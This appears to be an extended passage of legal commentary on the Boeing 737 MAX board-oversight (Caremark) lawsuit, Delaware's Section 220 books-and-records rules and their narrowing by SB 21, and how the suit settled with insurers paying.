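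Boeing's directors could cite more evidence of oversight than Blue Bell's could. They submitted eighty-eight exhibits and pointed to the audit committee, the yearly risk process, the internal auditors and the channels for ethics complaints. They noted that the audit committee had once dealt with FAA questions about battery problems on another plane, the 787 Dreamliner. Zurn answered that such occasions were isolated and that nobody had made the committee responsible for airplane safety.

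AmSouth's directors won *Stone v. Ritter* because they had a reporting system that covered money laundering, the subject of the suit. Boeing also had plenty of committees, auditors and presentations, but these allegedly dealt with finance, production and workplace injuries, not with whether its planes were safe to fly. After *Marchand*, a board can run several reporting systems and still face a prong one claim if none of them covers the company's most important risk.

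The defence's argument about certification was harder to reject. The directors said they had overseen safety by following the FAA's long review of whether the MAX was fit to fly. Zurn replied that they had followed it to learn when Boeing could start selling the plane. She also relied on Strine's point that a company's compliance with regulations does not show that its board monitors safety. She inferred the directors' purpose partly from the presentations they received, which carried slogans such as "Faster to Market" and "Break Cost Curve". This inference was reasonable on a motion to dismiss, but a trial might have overturned it, because a director can read a slide about schedules and still be reassured by a regulator's approval. However, directors who hear about a safety review only from managers eager to finish it have no way of learning that the company has misled the regulator, and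 the stockholders alleged that this was Boeing's situation.

The directors also mentioned factory visits, including one in June 2018, and slides that named safety as an "enduring value". Zurn thought such taglines fell well short of rigorous oversight.

### The 630,000 pages and the redactions

Much of this reasoning depends on assuming that what is missing from the records did not happen. Zurn noted in the first footnote of her opinion that the stockholders had used Section 220 before suing and had received more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Citing *Teamsters v. Chou*, she thought it fair to assume that any information clearing the directors would have appeared in those documents.

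Zurn's inference is stronger than one drawn from minutes alone because Boeing produced so many records, including directors' emails. Minutes can be thin because the drafter habitually leaves things out. But Zurn found no evidence in any of these records that, after the Lion Air crash, a director had sought or received further written information about MCAS, the sensor or pilot training. Stockholders may get less in future, because a Delaware statute of March 2025 narrowed what they can inspect.

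Still, the inference applies only to what people write down. Abrams and Shindel argued that testimony was "especially critical" for conversations in person or by telephone. They added that the judge in *Chou* had drawn the inference only for the pleading stage and had said that its truth "awaits a record". Laster also had a stronger basis for the inference in *Hughes v. Hu*, because Kandi had agreed in writing about what it had left to produce, while Zurn's footnote cited no such agreement.

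In the records it produced, Boeing had also redacted the entire legal memo for the December meeting, part of a February report from Luttig to the audit committee on legal matters including Lion Air, and most of four sets of board minutes. Zurn noted the redactions but still listed those four sets among the minutes whose passages on risk did not mention safety. She also cited thirteen exhibits, including one of those four sets, to show that the board often met without discussing safety at all.

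There is a fair reason to give the directors no credit for redacted text. A company may withhold legal advice, which is presumably what Boeing redacted, but directors who keep a memo secret can hardly ask a judge to assume it would clear them. But this creates a problem for careful boards. After an accident, directors may hear about the danger mainly from the company's lawyers. If the company withholds those discussions, its records will look as if the directors heard nothing.

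Six days after the ruling, the corporate lawyers Radin and Glasser (2021) published a law-firm alert whose title begins *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight of "Mission Critical" Product Safety* and goes on to say that boards also need "documentation demonstrating this oversight".

### Scienter, the Collins email and the Calhoun interviews

Under prong one the stockholders also had to plead scienter. Zurn thought Boeing's record supported the same inference of bad faith that Strine had drawn in *Marchand*. But she also wrote that "no inference is needed", because the directors' own words met the requirement, and that the record supported "an explicit finding of scienter". This was the most dangerous part of the ruling for the directors, because no charter clause could protect them from damages for a knowing failure.

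Collins wrote the first of these words on 15 March 2019, five days after the second crash, in a message to David Calhoun, then the lead director. He proposed devoting an entire board meeting, apart from required committee business, to "a review of quality within Boeing". The review would start with the MAX crashes, the grounding of some Air Force tankers and the crash of an Amazon cargo plane, then cover how Boeing built quality into its products. Collins wanted to present the plan carefully so that nobody would think the board had lost confidence in management or that the whole company had a quality problem, neither of which he believed. In a follow-up message, he recalled that board meetings at Medtronic, a medical device maker where both men had been directors, had opened with product quality and safety, before any discussion of financial results or the stock price. Calhoun forwarded the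 messages to Muilenburg, who replied that he had added safety data to his opening briefing for the board and to his monthly note.

Zurn read the emails as confirming that the directors knew the board should have had a way to receive and consider safety information. The passage about Medtronic is the strongest evidence for her reading, because it suggests that both men knew how a board can monitor product safety and had not brought the practice to Boeing.

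The emails are otherwise weak evidence of bad faith. Directors have scienter only if they know of their failure while it is happening, and Collins was writing after both crashes. Knowing that another board does something better is also different from knowing that one's own board is breaching its duty. And the stockholders had to disqualify a majority of the twelve directors, while the words Zurn relied on came mainly from Collins and Calhoun. The case against most of the other directors still depended on the inference that Zurn had said she did not need.

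Three days after the ruling, Abrams and Shindel objected that this use of the email "sets a dangerous precedent". They argued that "no director will dare to raise possible improvements" after an accident if a court may treat the suggestion as evidence of bad faith. They cited *Pettry v. Smith*, decided that June, in which the Court of Chancery said that a company's steps to repair a harm reflect a lack of bad faith by its board.

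The harm a proposal like Collins's can do to a board depends on what else is in the records. His email was damaging because the stockholders could also point to years in which the board had allegedly received no regular reports on airplane safety. If the board had already been receiving such reports, the same email would look like diligence. Boards without them most need a director to speak up, but on those boards the first written proposal for change is also likely to be the first written sign that the directors knew something was missing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a director to make the suggestion by telephone.

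Zurn also relied on newspaper interviews that Calhoun gave in 2019. Boeing's stated objective was to present the board as "an independent body that has exercised appropriate oversight". According to the complaint, Calhoun said that the board had met "very, very quickly" after Lion Air, had helped to evaluate the MAX's safety and had considered grounding it. He also allegedly said that the board had met within 24 hours of the Ethiopian crash and recommended grounding the plane. Zurn treated all these statements as knowingly false. She concluded that "at least Calhoun knew what the Board should have been doing all along", since someone who falsely claims that a board took certain steps presumably thinks it should have taken them.

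Abrams and Shindel attached transcripts and said that the stockholders had misquoted Calhoun. In their version, "very, very quickly" described how soon Muilenburg had briefed the directors, and Calhoun had told the interviewer that he could not give the number of hours. Even so, it is a generous description of an email that came after a week. They said that Calhoun had claimed only that, after the second crash, the board met within a day of learning that MCAS might be involved. They maintained that this was true, and that the board had recommended grounding the fleet on the morning of 13 March. The stockholders said that the board held its call about grounding only after the FAA had acted. Minutes that gave the time of the call might have resolved the disagreement, but Zurn found no minutes or agendas from November 2018 to March 2019 that mentioned a discussion of grounding. Her opinion links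 the claim of a meeting within 24 hours to the Ethiopian crash in its statement of the facts, but to the Lion Air crash in its analysis.

Zurn's wording may help explain why people so often mistake the decision for a verdict. "The Board publicly lied about if and how it monitored the 737 MAX's safety" sounds like a conclusion reached after a trial. Abrams and Shindel asked her to clarify that she had not resolved any disputed facts. They were right about the law, since a judge cannot make findings of fact on a motion to dismiss, and Zurn had set out the pleading standard before applying it. Her "finding" of scienter can therefore mean only that the stockholders had alleged it in enough detail for the case to continue.

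### The Lion Air crash as a red flag

Under prong two, the stockholders argued that the directors had ignored red flags. They originally counted Boeing's earlier safety problems among these, such as the Dreamliner's battery fires in 2013 and a 2015 settlement in which the company agreed to pay the FAA $12 million. At the hearing, their lawyer used these events under prong one instead, as examples of a poor reporting system. The remaining red flags were the Lion Air crash and the revelations that followed it.

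A prong two claim usually starts from a reporting system that brought the board a warning, so it fits awkwardly with a prong one claim that the board had no system. Zurn declined to decide whether stockholders can argue both at once. The directors' main defence under prong one was that they had "extensive reporting systems and controls", which is the usual starting point for a prong two claim. Zurn reasoned that even if they were right, they had still ignored the crash.

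Minutes that don't mention a warning often weaken a prong two claim, but Boeing's stockholders overcame this problem because the warning was in the newspapers. The directors could not have missed a crash that killed 189 people, and the *Journal* article specifically accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots and regulators. Collins's message and Muilenburg's memo of 13 November show that the accusation reached the board.

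In Zurn's view, the directors should have started an investigation immediately after the article. Instead, they accepted Muilenburg's assurances and treated the crash as an "anomaly", a public relations problem and a litigation risk. In February they formally put off any investigation of their own.

The directors had some reasons to wait. As Abrams and Shindel pointed out, the plane had crashed at sea off Indonesia, and Boeing depended on the authorities there to recover it and compile the data. Boeing's engineers and the FAA had concluded that the MAX could keep flying. Under *Caremark*, directors may assume that employees are honest until they have cause for suspicion, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a newspaper story that the chief executive called false gave them cause. The directors might also have argued that the February resolution was a business decision, which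 courts normally protect even when it turns out badly. But both sides had agreed to apply the *Rales* test, and Zurn treated the resolution as part of the board's failure to question what managers had told it, which she refused to call a mere "failed attempt" to deal with a red flag.

Her wording on knowledge was looser under prong two, where she wrote that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short, although *Stone v. Ritter* requires actual knowledge. This made little practical difference, since the prong one claim alone was enough for the suit to continue.

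### The claims that failed

Zurn dismissed the claim over Muilenburg's exit pay. The board had voted to remove him in December 2019, but not for cause, so he kept unvested stock awards worth about $38.6 million. The stockholders argued that the directors were buying his silence about how little oversight they had exercised. Zurn found nothing in the Section 220 production to suggest that Muilenburg had planned to turn on the board, and she thought the directors could reasonably have wanted to spare Boeing another public fight. Gaps in the same production had counted against the directors on airplane safety, but they counted against the stockholders on pay, because the stockholders had to plead specific facts to show that the board's deliberate decision was irrational or made in bad faith.

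Zurn also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, including the general counsel, the chief engineer and the chief compliance officer. The stockholders had explained why the directors could not be impartial about suing themselves, but not why they could not be impartial about suing the officers, and their briefs did not answer the defence's argument on this point. The board therefore kept the decision whether to sue the officers, and Zurn did not need to decide whether officers can face *Caremark* claims. The managers who allegedly knew most about the MAX's defects left the case at the start, unless they had also been directors. The outside directors, whom the managers had allegedly kept uninformed, had to go on defending it.

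## How stockholders obtain board records, and what changed in 2025

Boeing's stockholders inspected the company's records before suing, so they could quote a private email between two directors. Delaware law at the time let judges order companies to produce emails when board papers were not enough. The state's legislature rewrote that law in March 2025 through a statute known as SB 21, and stockholders making the same demand today would probably receive much less.

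### From a demand to the documents

A Section 220 demand is a sworn letter in which a stockholder asks to see particular records and explains why. The section, as amended by the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), sets no minimum holding. People who own shares through a broker or another nominee can also make a demand if they attach proof of ownership.

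The stockholder needs a proper purpose, meaning one "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder". Investigating wrongdoing by directors or officers qualifies if the stockholder has a "credible basis" to suspect it, which requires some evidence from which a judge can infer that wrongdoing may have occurred. Delaware's courts call this the lowest burden of proof in their law. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, by Holmes, Crough and colleagues, describes a July 2025 Delaware Supreme Court ruling in favour of a trust that held Amazon stock. The trust had cited pending lawsuits and investigations over Amazon's alleged anticompetitive practices. The court held that such proceedings can supply a credible basis once they have advanced beyond untested allegations, even if no court has decided the merits. A Boeing stockholder would have little trouble meeting this test after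 two crashes and a criminal investigation.

The two sides' lawyers then usually negotiate which records the company will produce. If they can't agree, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery, which holds a short trial on what the stockholder may inspect, not on whether anyone did anything wrong.

*City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (Mitchell, 2026) shows how long a demand for records can take. Dayforce, a payroll software company, agreed in August 2025 to sell itself to the private equity firm Thoma Bravo for about $12.3 billion. Three stockholders sent demands between 30 September and 5 November. Dayforce produced 54 documents by 24 December, and in January it certified that, to the best of its knowledge, its production was complete. The stockholders sued a week later and had a half-day trial in June. Mitchell, a magistrate of the court, ruled on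 6 August, about ten months after the first demand.

A certificate like Dayforce's can help stockholders argue later that documents the company did not produce do not exist, as Kandi's written agreement did in *Hughes v. Hu*. This argument is limited to the kinds of records the company agreed to look for.

Companies usually ask the stockholder to accept conditions before they produce any records, and SB 21 has now written these conditions into the statute. A company may impose reasonable limits on how the stockholder uses or shares the records. It may also require the stockholder to agree that everything in the records counts as part of any later complaint on the same subject, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

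A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint and the documents it relies on. Incorporation lets the directors show the judge everything the company produced, so they can answer a complaint that quotes one alarming sentence and leaves out the reassuring page that followed. Holmes and colleagues expect this to be especially useful to directors in Caremark cases, where the dispute is often about whether a reporting system existed. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly (2025) describes incorporation as automatic, but the statute only lets companies insist on it, as most presumably will.

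The company may also redact passages that are not "specifically related" to the stockholder's purpose. This could backfire in an oversight case. If a stockholder is investigating safety and the company redacts part of the minutes as unrelated, it has more or less conceded that the redacted part is not about safety. A judge could then conclude that the minutes record no discussion of safety, with more confidence than Zurn could at Boeing, where the redactions presumably covered legal advice. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, warn that too many redactions can hurt the defense on a motion to dismiss.

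### Why judges told stockholders to inspect first

Stockholders must plead specific facts before they have access to discovery, and Section 220 is the main way to get those facts. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Delaware's courts have encouraged stockholders to use it to gather evidence before they sue.

Holmes and colleagues think the judges hoped that a limited look at the records would help stockholders decide whether a lawsuit was worth pursuing. If the minutes show that the board received safety reports every quarter, a stockholder may drop the matter, which spares everyone a long fight over a motion to dismiss. If the minutes show no such reports, the stockholder can write a more specific complaint, and the judge has something better than newspaper reports to assess.

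The encouragement led stockholders to make more demands and ask for more records in each one, which burdened companies. According to Holmes and colleagues, some judges ordered inspections that came close to full discovery.

### When stockholders could get emails before 2025

Before SB 21, section 220 gave stockholders access to a company's "books and records" without defining the phrase, so judges decided case by case what it covered. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies When Emails Should Be Produced* (2019), the test was whether a document was "essential and sufficient" for the stockholder's purpose. Stockholders usually received formal board materials, such as minutes and presentations. They had to show a particular need for directors' emails, or for officers' documents that had never gone to the board.

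The leading case on emails involved Palantir, a data-analysis company, and KT4 Partners, a long-time investor. After KT4 asked for information that a contract entitled it to receive, Palantir amended the contract in September 2016 so that KT4 no longer qualified. KT4 made a Section 220 demand to investigate the amendment and other matters, including Palantir's repeated failure to hold annual stockholder meetings. The Court of Chancery ordered Palantir to produce many records but not emails.

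In January 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that exclusion in an opinion by Strine, who wrote *Marchand* later the same year. Midpage's *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir* (2019) explains that Palantir appeared to have handled the amendment informally by email and had not shown that any board papers about it existed. The emails were probably the only useful record, so KT4 needed them. But according to Potter Anderson's *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc* (2019), the court also repeated that judges will not order emails if board-level documents are enough for the investigation. A company that kept proper minutes could therefore usually keep its emails private.

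Judges sometimes went further. Holmes and colleagues cite a 2022 decision in which the Supreme Court found officers' emails essential to an investigation of the chip maker NVIDIA, because the stockholders had made specific allegations that officers had written to each other about the subject.

The other important ruling before SB 21 concerned how much a stockholder must prove to inspect any records. AmerisourceBergen, the drug distributor in *Teamsters v. Chou*, also faced government investigations and many lawsuits over whether it had properly monitored suspicious opioid orders. In May 2019, two institutional investors asked for nine years of board materials. The company refused, arguing that the investors had to explain what they would do with the documents and show that the suspected wrongdoing was actionable, meaning they could win a lawsuit over it.

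The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* in December 2020. It left a narrow exception for stockholders whose only aim is to sue and whose suit would certainly fail on a procedural ground, such as an expired time limit, according to Midpage's *Amerisourcebergen Corp v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020). The court also let the investors question a company representative about what records existed and who held them, because the company had refused to say.

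The ruling is particularly important for oversight claims. Stockholders generally need evidence of bad faith to recover damages from directors, and the best evidence is often in the records they are asking to see. If they had to prove a winning claim before inspecting those records, few would get to see them. Even so, winning the right to inspect can take years. The two investors filed their derivative complaint on 30 December 2021, according to *Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund v. Steven H. Collis* by their lawyers, BLB&G. That was more than two and a half years after their demand.

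### The closed list in SB 21

SB 21 defined the previously undefined phrase "books and records" in section 220 as a list of documents. The Court of Chancery may not order a company to produce anything else for a stockholder under that section unless one of two exceptions applies.

| Records a stockholder may inspect | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| The charter and the current bylaws | None |
| Minutes of stockholder meetings, and written consents that replace a vote at a meeting | Three years before the demand |
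| Written communications to stockholders generally | Three years |
| Minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any board or committee action | None |
| Materials provided to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken" by it | None |
| Annual financial statements | Three years before the demand |
| Agreements under section 122(18), which covers certain contracts between a company and its stockholders | None |
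| Questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers | None |

Stockholders can seek board minutes from any year, which helps them in oversight cases because a board may have neglected a risk for a decade before anyone was hurt. But they must now describe the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must be "specifically related" to their purpose.

As an exception, if a company does not have board minutes, stockholder minutes or annual financial statements, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", as far as this is "necessary and essential" for the stockholder's purpose. For listed companies the exception also covers the independence questionnaires. It does not cover board papers, so if a board never received a written report on safety, the court cannot use this exception to order a substitute, though it may help the stockholder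 to plead that the board received no such report.

Under the other exception, a stockholder can obtain any specific record by showing a "compelling need" for it and proving by clear and convincing evidence that it is necessary and essential. That standard is much higher than the usual civil one, under which a fact need only be more likely than not. The law firm Richards Layton (2025) places emails and text messages under this exception.

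The bill's first draft did not contain this exception. According to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), the legislature added it at the suggestion of the state bar association's corporation law section, and judges who read "compelling need" generously could greatly weaken the closed list. Some House members wanted an easier test, and the Delaware General Assembly's *HA 5 to SS 1 for SB 21* would have let stockholders obtain additional records by reasonably identifying them, showing that they existed, and proving on the ordinary civil standard that they were necessary. According to the Delaware General Assembly's *SB 21* (2025), the House defeated that amendment 31 to 8 and passed the bill 32 to 7. The Senate had already passed the bill with no votes against, and the governor signed it on 25 March 2025, the day of the House vote.

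The new rules apply only to demands that stockholders made after 17 February 2025, the day the bill was introduced. The events in question can be older, so a stockholder who now asks about a board's conduct in 2015 must use the new list.

### The first rulings

In *Dayforce*, the stockholders suspected that before the merger agreement was signed, the chief executive, David Ossip, had talked with Thoma Bravo about keeping his job. The company had told stockholders that no executive officer had done so. The day after the announcement, Ossip wrote, "This will continue to be fun!!", and news articles quoted him as saying that he wasn't going anywhere. Mitchell held that Ossip's statements and some mismatches between the company's account of the sale and its minutes gave the stockholders a credible basis to investigate.

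Mitchell still refused the stockholders the emails and other informal messages about Ossip's future. Mitchell acknowledged that the minutes, presentations and public disclosures "may not definitively resolve" when Ossip agreed to stay, but found that the stockholders had not shown that the messages were "the only meaningful source of the information". The stockholders had relied on *Palantir* and similar cases, which Mitchell said could still illustrate when informal records are appropriate but did not displace the heavier burdens in SB 21.

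The stockholders also asked for notes and emails from three executive sessions, the part of a board meeting that directors usually hold without most managers. Dayforce had told its stockholders about important discussions in these sessions, but its minutes recorded little more than the fact that they took place. Mitchell refused this request too, because the lack of separate minutes did not prove that any other record existed, let alone that the stockholders needed it. This standard is hard to meet because outsiders who have never seen a company's emails must identify specific ones and prove with strong evidence that they are necessary. Under the older cases, a gap in the minutes was often the best argument for getting emails, but Mitchell's ruling suggests that under SB 21 a gap alone will not be enough.

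The stockholders did win access to business plans and financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings. Mitchell relied partly on the board's review of them, which would seem to put them on the closed list. But Mitchell also held that they met the test for records outside the list, so the report leaves unclear which documents fall within the list's category of board materials. A magistrate's report also carries less weight than a judge's opinion, and either side could ask a judge to review this one.

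The Delaware Supreme Court has meanwhile kept it fairly easy for stockholders to use section 220. Rhode Island's public employee pension fund asked to inspect the records of Paramount, the media company, after news reports suggested that its controlling stockholder, Shari Redstone, was steering it towards a deal that would benefit her family. Many of the reports cited anonymous sources, and some appeared only after the fund made its demand. A magistrate refused to consider the later reports and found the evidence too weak, but Laster reversed the decision. The Supreme Court upheld Laster by three votes to two, as *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* explains (Barnard, 2026). Traynor wrote for the majority that a stockholder must normally rely on what was known at the time of the demand, but that a judge may consider later evidence in "exceptional circumstances"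 if it is material and does not unfairly prejudice the company. Reports from anonymous sources can also count if the judge finds them reliable in context.

This flexibility could matter after an accident, when the most useful facts often come out over several months. But it only affects whether a stockholder may inspect records at all. Under SB 21, even a stockholder with strong grounds for suspicion starts with the closed list.

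The statute's opponents also challenged it under the Delaware constitution, and the state Supreme Court ruled against them on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The ruling did not test the inspection rules, although some law firms reported it as a ruling on SB 21 as a whole. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) specifies that the court upheld sections 1 and 3 of the act, and the inspection rules are in section 2. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out the two questions before the court. One concerned the act's protections for deals in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict of interest, and the other was whether the legislature could extinguish claims that had already arisen. The legislature also left the inspection rules unchanged in its next round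 of amendments. Richards Layton's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to three other sections, in force since 1 August 2026.

### The case for and against the new rules

Supporters say the old system had become expensive and unpredictable. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes SB 21 as limiting "vexatious" demands. A company could spend months searching its executives' mailboxes for a stockholder who had met only the lowest burden of proof in Delaware and might never sue. With the closed list, both sides know in advance what the stockholder will normally receive. Supporters can also say that the change is smaller than it looks, because most judges already started with formal board materials and asked for a special reason before ordering more.

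The main objection comes from investors, especially public pension funds, which often bring these suits. *Recent Amendments to Delaware’s “Books and Records” Statute*, from NCPERS, an association of such funds, warns that the new burdens may make it harder for investors to uncover wrongdoing. A company's managers decide what goes into the board papers and usually help prepare the minutes. If managers have misled the board, or if the directors have discussed a danger only by email, the formal materials may look normal.

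SB 21's supporters have a good point about cost, and a stockholder should not get years of emails just because a newspaper reported something suspicious. But it is hard to justify the high standard of proof on cost alone, because a judge could control costs by limiting how many people's emails a company must search, or the dates the search must cover. SB 21 also makes a stockholder prove that a record is essential before seeing it, which protects a company with something to hide as well as one that only wants to avoid more searches.

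### Boeing's records under the new list

Nobody has tested Boeing's records against SB 21, since the stockholders made their demand years before the law passed. The classification below is based on the statute's wording and Mitchell's ruling.

| Boeing record | Place under the new rules | Could stockholders get it today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board and committee minutes from 2011 onwards | On the list, with no time limit | Yes, apart from legal advice and unrelated passages |
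| Presentations and memos for decisions the board made, such as approving the MAX | On the list | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| Presentations and memos that the board received for information only | On the list only if judges read "actions taken" broadly | In doubt |
| Dennis Muilenburg's emails, memos and monthly updates to the directors | Provided to the board, but mostly not for any decision | In doubt |
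| Talking points for the call of 23 November 2018 | Possibly the functional equivalent of missing minutes | In doubt |
| Arthur Collins's messages to David Calhoun | Outside the list | Probably not |
| Employees' complaints and engineers' risk analyses | Outside the list unless someone gave them to the board | Probably not |

The phrase "in connection with actions taken" is hard to apply to oversight claims, which are usually about boards that took no action. On a narrow reading, a stockholder could see the papers behind every decision Boeing's directors made but not a warning that they read and ignored. A judge might avoid that result by treating the board's February 2019 decision to delay an investigation as an action. Muilenburg's earlier messages about the Lion Air crash would then arguably be materials connected with that decision.

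Boeing had minutes of many meetings but none of the November call. The statute allows a functional equivalent if the company "does not have any of the books and records described". A judge could apply that to a single meeting without minutes, or only to a company that keeps no minutes at all. The two sides might also have to swap positions on whether the call was a board meeting. The stockholders dismissed it as an optional update, but they would want it to count as a meeting to obtain the talking points as a substitute for minutes.

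Most of Zurn's ruling on prong one would probably survive. Of the six deficiencies Strine listed in *Marchand*, a stockholder can allege four from formal records alone: no safety committee, no procedure that required managers to report on safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no regular discussion of it in the minutes. For the other two, the stockholder has to show that managers had warnings they did not pass on to the board, which normally takes the managers' own documents. Regulators, prosecutors and journalists might supply some of that evidence after two crashes, but would be less likely to after a smaller accident.

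Under SB 21, a court could infer less from records that don't mention safety. Zurn drew her inference from a huge production that included directors' emails. If a company produced only minutes and board papers, and none of them mentioned safety, that would still suggest the board had no regular reporting on it, since regular reporting usually leaves formal records. It would be much weaker evidence that no worried director had written to the chief executive. But SB 21 doesn't stop a company from volunteering more than a court can order. Directors with helpful emails could still hand them over, and if they didn't, a judge might reasonably wonder why.

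The passage on scienter would lose the most, because Collins's messages were the most important of the directors' statements that Zurn relied on. Without them, she would still have had Calhoun's newspaper interviews to compare with the minutes, and the inference of bad faith from *Marchand*. That would probably have been enough for the suit to continue, but it would have been harder to write of "an explicit finding of scienter".

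A stockholder could plead a claim under Caremark's second prong today without any emails. The crash and the article accusing Boeing of concealing MCAS were public, and the February minutes record the choice to put off an investigation. The stockholder would need that February entry, though, and Boeing might withhold it as legal advice because it summarised an update from the general counsel.

SB 21 does not restrict ordinary discovery, so stockholders whose complaint survives can still obtain directors' emails later in the case, but by then the parties may be close to settling. Boeing's directors agreed to settle about two months after Zurn's ruling, and under the new rules the stockholders might have had to negotiate without knowing what Collins had written.

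## What directors paid, and what changed at Boeing

Boeing's directors paid nothing to end the suit. They agreed to a $237.5 million settlement two months after Zurn's ruling, and insurers paid the whole sum to the company, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The settlement papers allowed the stockholders' lawyers up to $29.7 million of that, Carrier Management (2021) reported, but the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded them $18.26 million. That left Boeing with about $219 million, roughly 1% of the $20 billion the crashes had cost it.

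The final judgment records that the directors denied all fault, and it bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence against them. New York's comptroller, whose pension fund had led the suit, said the board had "failed in their fiduciary responsibility to monitor safety", but no court ever ruled on that claim.

### Why the insurers paid

Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover their leaders' legal costs and settlements. It is especially valuable in derivative suits, because Delaware law generally doesn't let a company reimburse directors for money they owe to the company itself.

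In February 2022 the stockholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, told Zurn why he had not asked any director to contribute (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). Boeing had $550 million of insurance, of which $270 million protected only directors and officers. The other $280 million also protected Boeing, so investors suing the company over its public statements could have used some of it up. Friedlander thought $550 million was more than the directors most likely to be liable could pay from their own wealth. He said that if he had insisted on personal payments, there would have been no settlement that drew on the insurance. He chose to get as much as he could from the insurers, and got about 43% of the $550 million.

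He also thought the prong one claim was weak, and expected it to be very hard to prove at trial that a bad-faith failure to set up a reporting system had led to the Lion Air crash. He preferred the claim that directors should have acted between the two crashes. Even if that claim succeeded, Boeing could recover only the losses that earlier action would have avoided, such as the costs of the Ethiopian crash and of a longer grounding. He had a reason to stress the weaknesses of his case, since he wanted a judge to approve the settlement, but his doubts fit the evidence. Missing records can show that a board had no reporting system, but not that such a system would have caught the fault in MCAS.

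Delay would also have let legal bills use up the insurance. Friedlander was sure that without a settlement Boeing's board would appoint a special litigation committee, which would have paused the suit. He did not expect the committee to clear the directors completely, but it might have settled for less money and dropped the governance reforms he was negotiating.

Directors' insurance policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and similar misconduct, but often only after a court has made a final finding of it. This gives both sides a reason to settle an oversight claim before judgment. The directors avoid a finding of bad faith, and the stockholders avoid the risk that insurers will refuse to pay the judgment.

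Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner had reported the same pattern across American public companies in *Outside Director Liability* (2006). They found thirteen cases from 1980 to 2005 in which outside directors, those who are not also executives, had paid damages or legal fees from their own pockets. That count covers securities suits as well as breaches of duty, so even fewer of the payments could have come from oversight claims.

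### Meta, and how often claims survive

The directors of Meta, Facebook's parent company, came closer to a judgment. Stockholders accused them of failing to stop repeated privacy violations, and of overpaying in a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the amount stayed sealed until a November court filing put it at $190 million. That was less than 3% of the $7 billion or more the stockholders had sought. The court approved the deal in April 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers were to pay.

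Bloomberg Law has described both Meta's trial and Blue Bell's as the first on a Caremark claim. Meta's opened first, but only Blue Bell's continued through all the testimony.

Most oversight suits end much earlier. In *Boeing*, the Fried Frank lawyers Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas wrote that judges used to dismiss Caremark claims almost always, and listed four that had survived in 2019 and 2020: *Marchand*, *Clovis*, *Hughes* and *Chou*. The claim against Boeing's directors became a fifth in 2021. These counts do not give a survival rate, because they leave out dismissed claims, such as those against the boards of the insurer MetLife in 2020 and the hotel company Marriott in 2021. Law firms tend to write to clients about the suits that survive, which can make survival look more common than it is.

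Weinstein and colleagues attribute the run of surviving claims to stockholders' greater use of Section 220 demands. If they are right, fewer claims may survive now that SB 21 has narrowed what stockholders can inspect, but the recent rulings are too few and too varied to tell.

| Ruling | What stockholders or other plaintiffs alleged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corcept Therapeutics, July 2025 | Directors ignored red flags of an illegal scheme | Dismissed |
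| Teligent, September 2025 | Directors and officers of a drug company failed to set up oversight of compliance with FDA rules | Mostly survived |
| A January 2026 ruling on sexual misconduct | Directors and a chief executive failed in their oversight duties | Survived |
| Boeing, August 2026 | Directors ignored red flags about manufacturing | Dismissed |

Bonadurer describes the Teligent ruling in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) covers the misconduct ruling and notes that such conduct is rarely the basis for an oversight claim.

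### Costs that insurance doesn't cover

Black, Cheffins and Klausner concluded that the main threat to outside directors is the time, aggravation and damage to reputation that a lawsuit brings. These harms are real but hard to measure. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) points out that the settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying, and a chief executive may place a high value on avoiding several hours of hostile questions in open court. It is impossible to say how much of the $190 million was paid for that reason, especially since the money came from insurers.

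Boeing's directors avoided a trial by settling, but they also gave up the chance to answer Zurn's opinion with evidence. Her statement that the board "publicly lied" is still in the law reports, and a denial of fault in a settlement will probably reach fewer readers.

There is less evidence that directors lost their seats because of the suit. Boeing had fired Muilenburg long before the ruling and chosen Calhoun to succeed him. Calhoun was still chief executive when Zurn treated his statements in newspaper interviews as knowingly false, and he stayed in the job until 2024. Five of the fifteen defendants in the first suit, including Calhoun, were sued again over the 2024 accident. The departures of the other ten are weak evidence of the suit's effect, because some of them had left the board before anyone sued.

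### What the board changed

In August 2019, more than two years before the settlement, Boeing's board created the Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and operation of the company's aircraft, though summaries of the settlement often list the committee among its terms. The grounding of the MAX had already given the directors a strong reason to act, and Strine had published *Marchand*, which emphasized missing committees, two months earlier. At most, the settlement made the committee harder to abolish and required managers to report more to it.

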